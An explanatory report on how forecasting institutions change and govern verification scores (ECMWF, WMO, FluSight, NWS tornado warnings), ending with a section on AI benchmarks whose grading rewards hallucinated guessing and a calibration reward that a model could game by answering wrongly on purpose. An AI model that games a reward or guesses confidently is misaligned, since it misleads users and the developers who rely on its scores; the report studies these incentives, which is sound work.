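SEEPS has been difficult to calculate outside ECMWF because it requires long rainfall records. *SEEPS4ALL* (Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio et al., 2026) provides the necessary statistics for 10,705 stations, mostly in Europe, along with software. As a demonstration, the paper compares ECMWF's AI and physics-based models for summer 2024. The AI model had the better SEEPS at every lead time up to ten days. The comparison covers only one season, but smoothing is less likely to explain this lead than it would a lead on RMSE, because blurrier models had done worse on SEEPS in WeatherBench 2.

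Ben-Bouallègue and colleagues also describe the diagonal score, a counterpart to SEEPS for probability forecasts. The diagonal score is equitable, so it can't be strictly proper. For rare events, their software calculates the Peirce skill score at thresholds that depend on the local climate. A report by COSMO, a consortium of European weather services, covers SEEPS, the EDI and the SEDI as measures for extreme rain, and researchers were still using the SEDI for that purpose in 2026.

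## Keeping old and new results comparable

When an institution switches to a new score, it can no longer compare its new results directly with its old ones. For example, a skill of 0.66 under FluSight's multibin score and an average WIS of 44 admissions are on different scales. The three main solutions are to apply the new score to old forecasts, measure old and new forecasts against a fixed reference, or accept a break in the record. Many institutions combine them.

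### Re-scoring old forecasts

Re-scoring means applying a new score to archived forecasts. ECMWF did this when it introduced SEEPS, a score for rain forecasts. In 2011, Rodwell published a SEEPS curve going back to 1993, which showed that forecasts for the tropics had also gained about two days of lead time. Without re-scoring, ECMWF would have needed years of new forecasts to see such a trend. ECMWF also kept its established headline scores, so no existing curve had to end.

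Re-scoring requires the original forecasts, because a new score can't be calculated from old average scores. FluSight's public archive contains the probability that each team gave to every bin, so researchers could convert these forecasts to quantiles and calculate the WIS. Suppose a team put 30% on an illness level between 2% and 3% of visits, 50% on 3% to 4%, and 20% on 4% to 5%. The cumulative probability is 80% at 4% of visits and 100% at 5%, so the 0.9 quantile lies between them, and 4.5% is a reasonable guess. That guess could be wrong by almost half a percentage point with the one-point bins of 2014/15, but the error would be negligible with the later bins, which were a tenth of a point wide. Converting quantiles to bins takes more guesswork, especially for extreme outcomes.

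Re-scoring can change a model's standing even if both scores are proper. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* scores the same hospital forecasts with the WIS on the original scale and after a log transformation. In 2022/23 the same five models led on both scales. But JHU_IDD-CovidSP came last of 18 models on the original scale, where it was 88% worse than the baseline, and was 18% better than the baseline on the log scale. A few very large misses at high admission counts could produce this pattern, since the log scale gives them less weight.

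### Why re-scoring can be unfair

Take Bracher's season that is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5, and add a second forecaster. Forecaster A honestly gives each week a probability of one third. Forecaster B gives week 4 a probability of 0.98 and the other two weeks 0.01 each. If the multibin score counts one week on either side, their scores are:

| Week of the peak | A, multibin | B, multibin | A, log score | B, log score |
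| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.405 | −0.010 | −1.10 | −4.61 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.405 | −0.010 | −1.10 | −4.61 |
| Average | −0.270 | −0.007 | −1.10 | −3.08 |

B wins under the multibin score and A wins under the log score. The log score ranks the published forecasts correctly, because anyone who relied on B's would have been badly surprised two times out of three. But it may not rank the forecasters correctly, since B may have believed exactly what A believed and reported something narrower because the multibin score rewarded it. In that case, B would have reported one third for each week if the log score had been announced in advance, and would have tied with A. Nobody can tell from the archive whether B fitted the forecast to the score or was overconfident.

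The same thing can happen with single-value forecasts. In the first section's example, a forecaster scored on absolute error did best by reporting 100 admissions. If the organisers later re-score with squared error, that forecaster looks worse for having followed the instructions, with an expected penalty of 4,000 compared with 2,400 for someone who reported 140.

In 1985, Murphy and Daan wrote about the need for scores to be consistent with the instructions forecasters receive. Gneiting argued in 2011 that anyone who asks for single-value forecasts should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median, and use a score consistent with it.

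Re-scoring is fairer when honest forecasting is the best strategy under both scores, as it is for the WIS on the original and log scales. A team that believes there is a 90% chance of at most 200 admissions also believes there is a 90% chance that the logarithm will be at most log 200, so its honest quantiles are the same either way. JHU_IDD-CovidSP's team would have had no reason to misreport its beliefs under either score, but it might have built a different model if it had known that small states would count for more.

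Re-scoring also works better if forecasters had little opportunity to adapt to the old score. ECMWF's rain forecasts from 1993 came from a physics-based model and would probably have looked much the same if SEEPS had already existed. But an AI model trained on squared error might have produced very different forecasts if trained on another score.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

Some years are easier to forecast than others, so ECMWF compares its main forecasts with ERA5-based forecasts, which are a fixed reference. If the gap between the two grows, most of the change reflects ECMWF's improvements.

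Suppose the average error of ECMWF's main forecast rises from 50 metres one year to 51 the next, while the error of the ERA5 forecast rises from 60 to 66. The main forecast's error has gone up by 2%, but its advantage over ERA5 has grown from 17% to 23%. The weather became harder to predict, and the newer model lost less accuracy than the older one used for ERA5.

A persistence forecast, which assumes the weather won't change, can serve as a simpler reference. In their 2025 evaluation, Haiden and colleagues used one to interpret the record low RMSE of ECMWF's six-day forecasts. In the southern hemisphere, the persistence forecast's error had also fallen, so less changeable weather had probably helped. In the northern hemisphere it had risen, which makes the record there better evidence of progress.

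A fixed reference adjusts for how hard the weather was to predict, but it doesn't put two different scores on the same scale. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the baseline gives it 50%, and the event happens. The forecaster's skill relative to the baseline is 0.96 under the Brier score and 0.85 under the log score. If an institution switched from one score to the other, its measured skill would change even if its forecasts stayed the same. The reference can also drift, because better observations may improve the forecasts from a fixed model. Rodwell and colleagues found that this effect was small for rain forecasts between 1995 and 2008.

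### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

FluSight uses its baseline forecast as a reference, but teams don't always forecast every week and place. A team that skips the difficult weeks will usually have a better average score. Relative WIS is designed to reduce this problem by comparing models two at a time, using only the forecasts that both submitted:

$$\theta_{ij} = \frac{\text{average WIS of model } i \text{ on shared forecasts}}{\text{average WIS of model } j \text{ on shared forecasts}}$$

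The next step is to take the geometric mean of a model's ratios against all $M$ models, including itself, and divide it by the same figure for the baseline:

$$\text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\left(\prod_{j}\theta_{ij}\right)^{1/M}}{\left(\prod_{j}\theta_{\text{baseline},\,j}\right)^{1/M}}$$

A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Here is an invented example with two weeks, where model B skips the first:

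| Model | WIS in week 1 | WIS in week 2 | Average WIS | Ratio to baseline on shared weeks | Relative WIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| B | none | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

B has the better average and the better ratio to the baseline, but only because it did not forecast week 1, when the baseline was hard to beat. In the one week that both models forecast, A did better. Relative WIS includes that comparison and ranks A first.

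The adjustment can change a model's rank considerably. In 2021/22, a model called SigSci-CREG submitted 89% of the requested forecasts and had an average WIS of 27.4, better than three other models. But its relative WIS of 1.97 was the worst, which suggests that it mostly skipped forecasts on which scores were high.

Relative WIS also makes it easier to compare seasons of different sizes. The average WIS of CMU-TimeSeries, a model from Carnegie Mellon University, rose from 12.5 in 2021/22 to 44.5 in 2022/23, when there were far more admissions. But its relative WIS improved from 0.74 to 0.67.

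But a model's relative WIS depends partly on which other models take part. In the invented example, A's relative WIS would be 0.70 instead of 0.63 if B had not entered. Comparing shared forecasts also doesn't show how a team would have done in the weeks it skipped. CDC therefore evaluated only models that submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts, which excluded three models in 2021/22 and 12 in 2022/23.

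### FluSight's new target

By 2021/22, FluSight had changed both its score and what it asked teams to forecast, which had been the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. The COVID-19 pandemic changed when people went to a doctor, and COVID-19 causes symptoms similar to influenza. If FluSight had kept the old target, it would have been measuring something different under the same name.

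The new target was the number of people admitted to hospital each week with laboratory-confirmed influenza. These data came from a reporting system that the US government had set up during the pandemic, and hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until 2 February 2022. Researchers can re-score FluSight's older forecasts with the WIS, but they can't turn those forecasts of outpatient visits into forecasts of hospital admissions.

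The results before and after the change look easy to compare until we see what lies behind them:

| | 2015/16 | 2021/22 | 2022/23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | National illness level, one week ahead | Hospital admissions in states and territories, one to four weeks ahead | Same as 2021/22 |
| Score | Multibin log score | WIS | WIS |
| Baseline | Based on past seasons | Latest weekly number carried forward | Same as 2021/22 |
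| Models that beat the baseline | 9 of 14 | 6 of 23 | 12 of 18 |

The drop from 9 of 14 to 6 of 23 doesn't show that influenza forecasting got worse, because the target, score and baseline all changed. (The later counts include FluSight's own ensemble, and the totals also include the baseline. Leaving both out, 5 of 21 models beat the baseline in 2021/22 and 11 of 16 did in 2022/23.)

The two later seasons are easier to compare, but the increase has more than one possible explanation. The group of models changed, since only 13 modelling groups submitted enough forecasts in both seasons. Ten of the groups' models appear under the same name in both sets of results, and all ten had a better relative WIS in the second season. Their developers may have improved them after a first season with very little past data. But the baseline may also have become easier to beat. It carries the latest number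 forward, so it does badly when admissions rise steeply, as they did in autumn 2022, when they reached a peak of 26,600 in one week.

Some measures can still be compared across a change of target. A 95% interval should contain 95% of outcomes whether the forecast is for doctor visits or hospital admissions. The 95% intervals from FluSight's ensemble contained 89% of one-week-ahead admissions in 2021/22 and 86% in 2022/23, so they were too narrow in both seasons. Researchers could calculate the same figure for the older forecasts to see whether teams had become more or less overconfident. It would not show whether teams had become more accurate, because a team can capture more outcomes just by widening its intervals.

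### Running old and new procedures in parallel

An institution can make a break in the record less damaging by calculating both the old and new scores for a while. The WMO planned this when it revised the standard procedures that forecasting centres use to score and compare their global weather models. The revision reduced the spacing of the scoring grid from 2.5° to 1.5° (from about 280 km to 170 km at the equator) and gave every centre the same climatology for calculating anomaly correlations (ECMWF, 2011).

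Each change can alter a score without any change in the forecasts. A finer grid includes smaller weather features, which are easier to misplace. The climatology matters because the anomaly correlation compares departures from it. Take four places where the forecast heights are 10 metres above, below, above and below average, and the observed heights are 10 metres above, below, below and above. The correlation is 0. Now suppose a new climatology is 20 metres lower at the first place and 20 metres higher at the second:

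| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast departure, old climatology | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | |
| Observed departure, old climatology | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Forecast departure, new climatology | +30 | −30 | +10 | −10 | |
| Observed departure, new climatology | +30 | −30 | −10 | +10 | 0.8 |

The forecast and the weather have not changed, but the correlation has risen from 0 to 0.8. Real climatologies differ much less than in this example, but even a small jump could be mistaken for a year's progress.

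WMO planned to run the new system in parallel with the old one during a transition period. ECMWF became the lead centre for exchanging the scores. According to WMO (2012), some centres had begun using the new procedures or planned to by mid-2012, and several had studied how the change affected their scores.

An overlap lets people estimate the size of the jump. If a model scores 70% under the old procedure and 72% under the new one in the same year, a reader could raise the older part of its curve by two points, assuming the gap is the same in other years. The gap also has to be estimated for each model, because a finer grid may affect a model with smooth forecasts less than one with a lot of small-scale detail.

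In November 2024, ECMWF changed the forecast behind its long-term score curves without causing a jump. The curves used to score its high-resolution forecast, and now score the control forecast, the ensemble member that starts from the best estimate of current conditions. Haiden and colleagues explain that the two forecasts became identical with that month's upgrade, so the switch did not affect the scores.

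### Tornado warnings: from counties to polygons

Until October 2007, the US National Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties. It then began issuing them for polygons that forecasters drew around the threatened area. *NOAA/National Weather Services' Storm-Based Warnings*, by Ferree, Looney and Waters, reported that this reduced the area under warning by about 70% in a 2005 trial. People outside the storm's path no longer had to take shelter just because they lived in the same county.

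The old scoring rules didn't suit the new warnings. A tornado anywhere in a warned county counted as a hit, even if it was far from the area the forecaster was worried about. The rules could also inflate the number of false alarms. The National Weather Service's *2007 Verification Statistics for NWS Ruskin* explains that a polygon touching four counties counted as four warnings, so a single report of severe weather would verify one and leave three unverified.

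To see how much the rules mattered, a team at the service scored the tornado warnings of 2005 both ways. The results are in the National Weather Service's *Storm-Based Warnings Team Report* (2007):

| Forecast offices | Tornadoes warned, by county | Tornadoes warned, by polygon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offices in the trial | 86% | 66% |
| Other offices | 71% | 52% |
| All offices | 76% | 57% |

The team worried that forecasters would not use small polygons properly if this made them miss their official goals. The concern was realistic, since the office in Midland, Texas, said many of its forecasters were reluctant to extend warnings across several counties because they feared this would hurt their verification scores. The team concluded that the service could not fully adopt polygons until it changed its goals.

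The service introduced new goals for 2008, which Ferree and colleagues had said would draw on data from the 2005 trial. The National Weather Service's *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures* lists them separately from the old ones and marks them as new measures:

| Official goal | 2007, by county | 2008, by polygon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tornadoes warned | 76% | 67% |
| False alarms | 75% | 74% |
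| Average lead time | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |

Someone who joined the two sets of goals into one line might think that the service expected its warnings to get worse.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, made old and new results comparable by defining measures that they could calculate identically for every year from 1986 to 2016. The official measures had also changed in how they treated late warnings. Under the county rules, a warning issued halfway through a tornado counted as a full hit. Under the polygon rules, the service scores the share of the tornado's minutes that were under warning, so the same warning counts as about half a hit. Brooks and Correia instead checked whether a warning was in place before the tornado began.

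By this measure, forecasters warned of 66% of tornadoes in advance in 2006, 68% in 2007 and 67% in 2008. Brooks and Correia found no significant change when forecasters began issuing warnings as polygons.

This is surprising, because re-scoring the 2005 warnings had suggested a large drop. If late warnings also count as hits, as they did under the county rules, the figure is 76% for 2005 and 75% for 2008, whereas the re-scored figure for 2005 was only 57%. The most likely explanation is that forecasters drew their polygons differently once the official score depended on them. Forecasters in the trial said they had made their polygons too small at first. Differences in the storms or in the software may also have contributed, but the gap fits the main objection to re-scoring, that people would have made different forecasts under the new rules.

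The common measures also helped explain why the official lead time had risen. Under the county rules, the service counted a tornado without advance warning as having a lead time of zero, so the official average was the share of tornadoes with advance warning multiplied by the average lead time for those tornadoes. Brooks and Correia found that lead time for tornadoes with advance warning averaged 18.8 minutes and had no significant trend from 1986 to 2011. At that average, if forecasters warn of 70% of tornadoes in advance, the official figure is about 13 minutes. The official figure had risen because forecasters were warning of a larger share of tornadoes, not because they were warning earlier.

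The largest change in performance came in 2012, although the official definitions stayed the same. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 53% in 2013, and the average lead time for those tornadoes was 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. False alarms also fell. Brooks and Correia attribute this to shorter warnings and to forecasters apparently requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning, after calls to reduce false alarms.

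These measures can be compared before and after 2007 because they leave out what happens after a tornado begins. If a tornado moves out of its warning polygon after five minutes and continues for another 20, it still counts as warned in advance, although people in the rest of its path may have had no warning.

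## Who decides on a change, and how

Institutions have different procedures for changing a forecast score. The procedure affects how quickly they can correct a fault and whether people with a stake in the old score help decide on the change.

| Scores | Who proposes a change | Who decides | How long a change took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF's headline scores | A temporary sub-group of its advisory committee | The committee, then ECMWF's Council | Eight months from the sub-group's report to adoption (2010–11) |
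| WMO's standard scores for weather models | A coordination group of forecasting centres | WMO's Executive Council or Congress | Three years to approval, then over a year for most centres to adopt (2008–12) |
| FluSight's score | CDC and the competing teams | CDC | The gap between two seasons (2019) |
| Default scores in forecast hub software | Anyone who uses the software | The software's maintainers | Until each hub installs the new version |

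### ECMWF's sub-groups

A change of strategy led ECMWF to review its headline scores around 2010. Rodwell explains that the new strategy gave more attention to rain and surface wind, partly because users wanted this, and prompted the Technical Advisory Committee to set up a sub-group on verification measures. Pertti Nurmi of the Finnish Meteorological Institute convened the sub-group. Nurmi (2011) reports in *New ECMWF Headline Verification Measures* that an invited international team of experts made the recommendations. The chosen scores had to cover rare and severe weather, and conditions at the surface and higher up.

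The sub-group's final report is dated 7 October 2010. That month, the committee endorsed two primary and four supplementary headline scores, according to ECMWF's next evaluation. Andersson and Richardson report in *Forecast performance 2011* that ECMWF's Council adopted the scores in June 2011. ECMWF already used the two primary scores, the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height and the CRPS for temperature at a height of about 1.5 km. SEEPS was one of the four new supplementary scores.

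Wilson (2010) showed slides from the final report at a seminar that November. The slides also list the extreme dependency score and two of its successors for severe weather, but ECMWF made none of them a headline score. This turned out well, since a forecaster can get a perfect extreme dependency score by warning every time.

ECMWF's own staff had designed SEEPS, the score ECMWF adopted to judge its own forecasts. The outside experts and the member states gave some protection against a self-serving choice. A comparison of five weather centres found the same ranking with SEEPS as with older scores, but it appeared only in 2012, after the Council had adopted SEEPS.

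The committee set up another sub-group for 2015–2016, under François Lalaurette of France, to look at performance measures and targets for ECMWF's next strategy (ECMWF). *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*, by Haiden, Richardson and colleagues, describes the two scores that the sub-group recommended adding. One measures skill in forecasting the average temperature of the third week ahead. The other is the share of five-day temperature forecasts with large errors, meaning a CRPS above 5 K.

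The share of large errors is easy to explain, but it isn't a proper score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a winter night will stay cloudy, at −2 °C, and a 40% chance that it will clear, at −20 °C:

| Report | CRPS if cloudy | CRPS if clear | Chance of a "large error" | Expected CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% cloudy, 40% clear (honest) | 2.9 K | 6.5 K | 40% | 4.3 K |
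| 50% cloudy, 50% clear | 4.5 K | 4.5 K | 0% | 4.5 K |

The false report has a worse expected CRPS but never counts as a large error. ECMWF uses the measure to track progress and also publishes the CRPS, so the incentive probably does little harm. It would matter more if developers tuned the ensemble to reduce the number of large errors.

The newest sub-group is reviewing scores for forecasts several weeks or months ahead. Under ECMWF's terms of reference (2024), it is to consult member states and other experts, look for gaps in the existing measures and recommend changes. *Update about the work of Subgroup to Review User Relevant Sub Seasonal Verification* (Imamovic, Brookshaw and colleagues, 2026) lists nine members from eight countries and seven from ECMWF. A survey of users drew 48 responses. In June 2026 the sub-group was still asking users whether user needs or forecast skill should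 drive new products.

An early test shows how those two aims can get mixed up. On a small sample, forecasts of the number of dry days looked more skilful when a dry day was defined as having under 1 mm of rain rather than under 0.1 mm. Imamovic and colleagues note that 1 mm may also be more relevant to users. If so, it is the better threshold, but the higher skill isn't a reason to choose it. An institution that picks tests for its own forecasts should find out what users need before it looks at the results.

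### WMO's standard scores

WMO prescribes scores so that people can compare weather models from different countries. In 2012, its manual required centres to calculate the mean error, RMSE and anomaly correlation for most quantities, as well as the S1 score for sea-level pressure. A draft of the next manual kept S1, although the score encourages forecasters to exaggerate pressure gradients.

The same draft, printed in WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2012), sets out how to change the rules. The coordination group, made up of experts from forecasting centres, proposes a change together with a team that oversees forecasting systems. WMO's Commission for Basic Systems, a technical body, approves the change, and the Executive Council or Congress makes the final decision. (WMO has since replaced the commission in a reorganisation.)

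WMO's new grid and climatology, described in the previous section, went through similar stages. The head of the overseeing team proposed the coordination group in 2008 because the existing procedures were many years old. The commission endorsed the group in 2009 and recommended the revised procedures in 2010, and Congress approved them in May 2011 (ECMWF). A year later, four of 14 centres had at least partly adopted them, six planned to do so by the end of 2012, and four had given no date. ECMWF had started adopting them in 2010, before Congress voted.

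WMO handles routine updates more simply. Each year, the centre that monitors weather balloons revises the list of stations used for verification, usually after consulting the other centres by email. The lead centre then tells everyone when to start using the new list. Congress doesn't have to vote, so the list can change as stations open or close.

Agreeing on scores for surface weather took much longer. The coordination group began discussing them in January 2011, drawing on ECMWF's review and on advice from WMO's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. The working group recommends methods and trains people to use them, but it can't change the standard. By May 2012, the coordination group had decided it needed more research on questions such as how to match a model's grid to a weather station. Another WMO group agreed on a draft in October 2014, but ECMWF noted afterwards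 that nobody had yet defined a file format for exchanging the scores.

In the meantime, ECMWF collected rain forecasts from the Japanese, US and British centres, calculated SEEPS for them and published the results on the lead centre's website. It could do this without a new standard because it had the forecasts themselves.

The same few people worked in several of these bodies. David Richardson of ECMWF, who had helped design SEEPS, chaired the coordination group. Anna Ghelli, who represented the Joint Working Group at the 2012 meeting, also worked at ECMWF, which runs the lead centre and has its own model in the comparison. The only other centres represented at the meeting were those of Canada, Japan and the UK. Overlap like this is hard to avoid in a small field, and it probably makes the rules better informed. Governments have the final say but depend on specialists to tell them if a formula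 is faulty.

The comparison also relies on each centre to calculate its own scores, partly against its own analysis of the actual weather. If that analysis shares some of the errors in the centre's model, those errors won't show up in the scores. British and Japanese researchers studied how much the choice of analysis affects the scores, and the group agreed to publish summaries of their work.

### CDC and the teams it scores

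CDC can act faster than WMO because it runs FluSight and can set new rules before each season. The 2018/19 guidelines that Bracher cites were still preliminary in a file dated 18 September 2018, only weeks before forecasting usually began. This leaves teams little time to adapt their models.

CDC has also dropped a measure between seasons. One year's rules made the log score the only official measure, but still asked teams for single-value forecasts and told them to aim for the lowest absolute error (CDC). Researchers could therefore still calculate the old measure, and do so fairly, because teams knew what to aim for.

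CDC's staff know how late reports change the data and how officials use the forecasts, but without working with the teams they would not know how the teams' models respond to a score. The multibin score came from a practical concern about revised data. An outside statistician designing a proper score might not have known how large those revisions were.

The risk is that teams help write the rules that rank them, and have often built their systems around those rules. When Reich and colleagues defended the multibin score in 2019, two of the eight authors were from CDC and six were from universities and a national laboratory whose groups had competed in FluSight. Their reply carries a disclaimer and discloses a competing interest, but the affiliations are more informative because they show that organisers and competitors were defending the score together. Their argument may still be right, but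 their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight people with no part in the challenge.

One of the eight, Roni Rosenfeld, had also worked on a forecasting system described in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*. The system combines several models and sets their weights separately for each evaluation measure, including the multibin score. A team with such a system has adapted to the official score but can adapt to a new one fairly easily by recalculating the weights.

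FluSight teams also built a joint ensemble, which *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* evaluates. The article acknowledges that CDC's score could encourage teams to modify their forecasts, but says the teams in this project had not done so. Most of the individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, while the ensemble was tuned to CDC's version, which could still make the ensemble's forecasts too narrow. The article notes that scoring a single bin would give everyone the same goal.

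People inside FluSight knew about the fault and wrote about it openly, and Bracher, at the University of Zurich, argued about it publicly in a letter. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes a change by CDC from the 2019–20 season to his letter and the reply, and *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* confirms that the single-bin log score took effect that season. The dates alone could not show that the letter influenced CDC. The attribution makes this more likely, but it is a passing remark in a paper about forecasting methods, and a published account of CDC's reasons would be much better evidence.

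### Defaults in hub software

The choice of score in a forecast hub depends largely on the submission format and the software. A hub that asks for 23 quantiles can calculate the weighted interval score (WIS) directly, but its organisers would need to change what teams submit to use the log score without guessing the shape of the distribution between and beyond those quantiles.

The Consortium of Infectious Disease Modeling Hubs, a group of research teams, maintains the hubverse. Its evaluation package, hubEvals, relies on scoringutils, a separate package developed by Nikos Bosse, Sebastian Funk and others. If organisers don't choose any scores, the software uses a default set suited to the type of forecast, which for quantiles includes the WIS and interval coverage. A new hub with little time or statistical help will probably keep the defaults.

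This gives the maintainers considerable influence, although they have no authority over any hub. Users can report problems in the public code repositories, and the maintainers decide what to change. A correction or a mistake can then reach many hubs without a separate negotiation at each one. Hubs may install a new version at different times, so they should state which version they used when they publish their results.

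Open code makes such mistakes easier to find. In 2022, Bracher and colleagues corrected two WIS values in their article and added a link to their code, which the original had left out, so anyone can now check the new values.

### Adding a score or replacing one

ECMWF has mostly added headline scores, while CDC has replaced FluSight's main score twice. This difference fits how the scores are used. FluSight ranks teams, so if two official scores had different leaders, CDC would still have to say which one counted. ECMWF doesn't use its headline scores to pick a winner, so it can report old and new ones side by side.

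Committees also agree more easily to an addition, because nobody loses a curve they use. But the two reviews took ECMWF from two headline scores to eight, and a longer list makes it more likely that at least one score will look good in any given year. Publishing the whole list every year, as ECMWF does, makes it harder to mention only the good scores.

### Changes during a competition

ECMWF also runs the AI Weather Quest, a competition to forecast the weather a few weeks ahead. Its advisory board includes people from WMO, Microsoft, an energy company, a US water agency and a German university. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026), the board discussed teams that miss a forecast for technical reasons. Similar competitions allow one missed forecast per period. The organisers said they could not add such a rule during the first edition but might consider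 it for the second. In the meantime, teams could email missing forecasts.

Changing the rule partway through would have treated teams differently depending on when they had missed a forecast. The organisers were freer to change how they explained the results. The board asked for a warning against judging models by a single metric. ECMWF drafted one straight away, explaining that the leaderboards use a global average, which doesn't show how a model performs in different regions or for different uses.

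The board also heard a participant's proposal to highlight how models had performed in real extreme events, but ECMWF didn't have the staff to do this systematically. Ranking models on these events would need careful design. Tilmann Gneiting had warned an earlier ECMWF workshop that a "silly" forecast of a severe windstorm every day would score well if judged only on days with severe windstorms (ECMWF's *The challenge of weather forecast verification*). Using past events as examples in a webinar avoids this problem, as long as they don't affect the rankings.

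### Outside critics and open archives

Bracher could test the multibin score on real forecasts without CDC's permission because the FluSight teams had put theirs in a public archive. He published his code so the teams could check his work. Without the archive, he could still have proved that the score was improper, but not shown how much a leading team's scores would have improved. Nicholas Reich and Evan Ray, who were among those who signed the reply to him, then worked with him to argue for the WIS using the same archive.

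WMO's lead centre keeps an archive of scores that the forecasting centres have calculated. An outsider can use it to see whether a centre's RMSE has improved, but not to test a new score. ECMWF has released the forecasts themselves from the first competition period of the AI Weather Quest, and people have downloaded them in large numbers.

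## AI safety benchmarks found to reward the wrong behaviour

AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model and use them during development to choose data and methods. A faulty metric can therefore change how models behave as well as how they rank. The three checks from the forecasting cases also work here: scoring answers that need no skill, asking whether a system could score higher by misreporting its beliefs, and seeing what happens when developers train a system to maximise the score.

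| Measure | Behaviour it rewards | Check that reveals the fault | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on factual questions | Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Misreporting | Some newer tests subtract points for wrong answers |
| Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Spotting the odd answer out | No-skill answers | The maintainers published a two-option version |
| Hallucination rate | Declining to answer | No-skill answers | The publisher reports it next to accuracy |
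| Rewards for well-judged confidence | Wrong answers on purpose | Strong optimisation | Researchers tested rewards without this loophole |
| Brier Index | Slight exaggeration when there are few questions | Misreporting | The authors withdrew a claim and kept the index |

### Accuracy and guessing

A language model "hallucinates" when it confidently states a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so on average it scores higher than a model that admits ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different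 wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing made-up facts could score a 5 or 6.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns show what the same answers would score if each mistake cost one point or three:

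| | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Mistakes cost 1 | Mistakes cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes. Its lead came from guessing more often, since GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, when the researchers told both models always to give their best guess.

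### The abstention penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If $t$ is the threshold, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering. This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 version gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) With a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the test is ordinary accuracy. Some university entrance exams in India already deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

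Stating the rule in the question matters because the right level of caution depends on it. Kalai and colleagues call this an "open rubric". To see how it changes incentives, they tested a simple way to reduce hallucination: the model answers twice, and the system replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Mistakes cost 1, rule not stated | The same, with the check | Mistakes cost 1, rule stated, no check |
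| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score once each mistake lost a point. A developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule alone also helped all four models. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so never answering would have scored better. The models knew the rule and could have declined to answer, so their negative scores show overconfidence, whereas the metric was at fault when always forecasting "no tornado" beat Finley.

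The case study shows that scoring by accuracy penalizes one useful fix. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected such fixes, or how much current hallucination benchmark grading causes. Developers can use other scores in training, whatever leaderboards report.

### Which tests now penalise wrong answers

Anthropic has reported a "net score" for its models that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark with the same rule in November 2025. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, cites Kalai and colleagues on how grading rewards guessing. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on the benchmark's difficult questions.

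By October 2026 the best model scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a scale from −100 to 100. That version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The company published the old and new scores side by side and explained that the lower scores did not mean the models had got worse.

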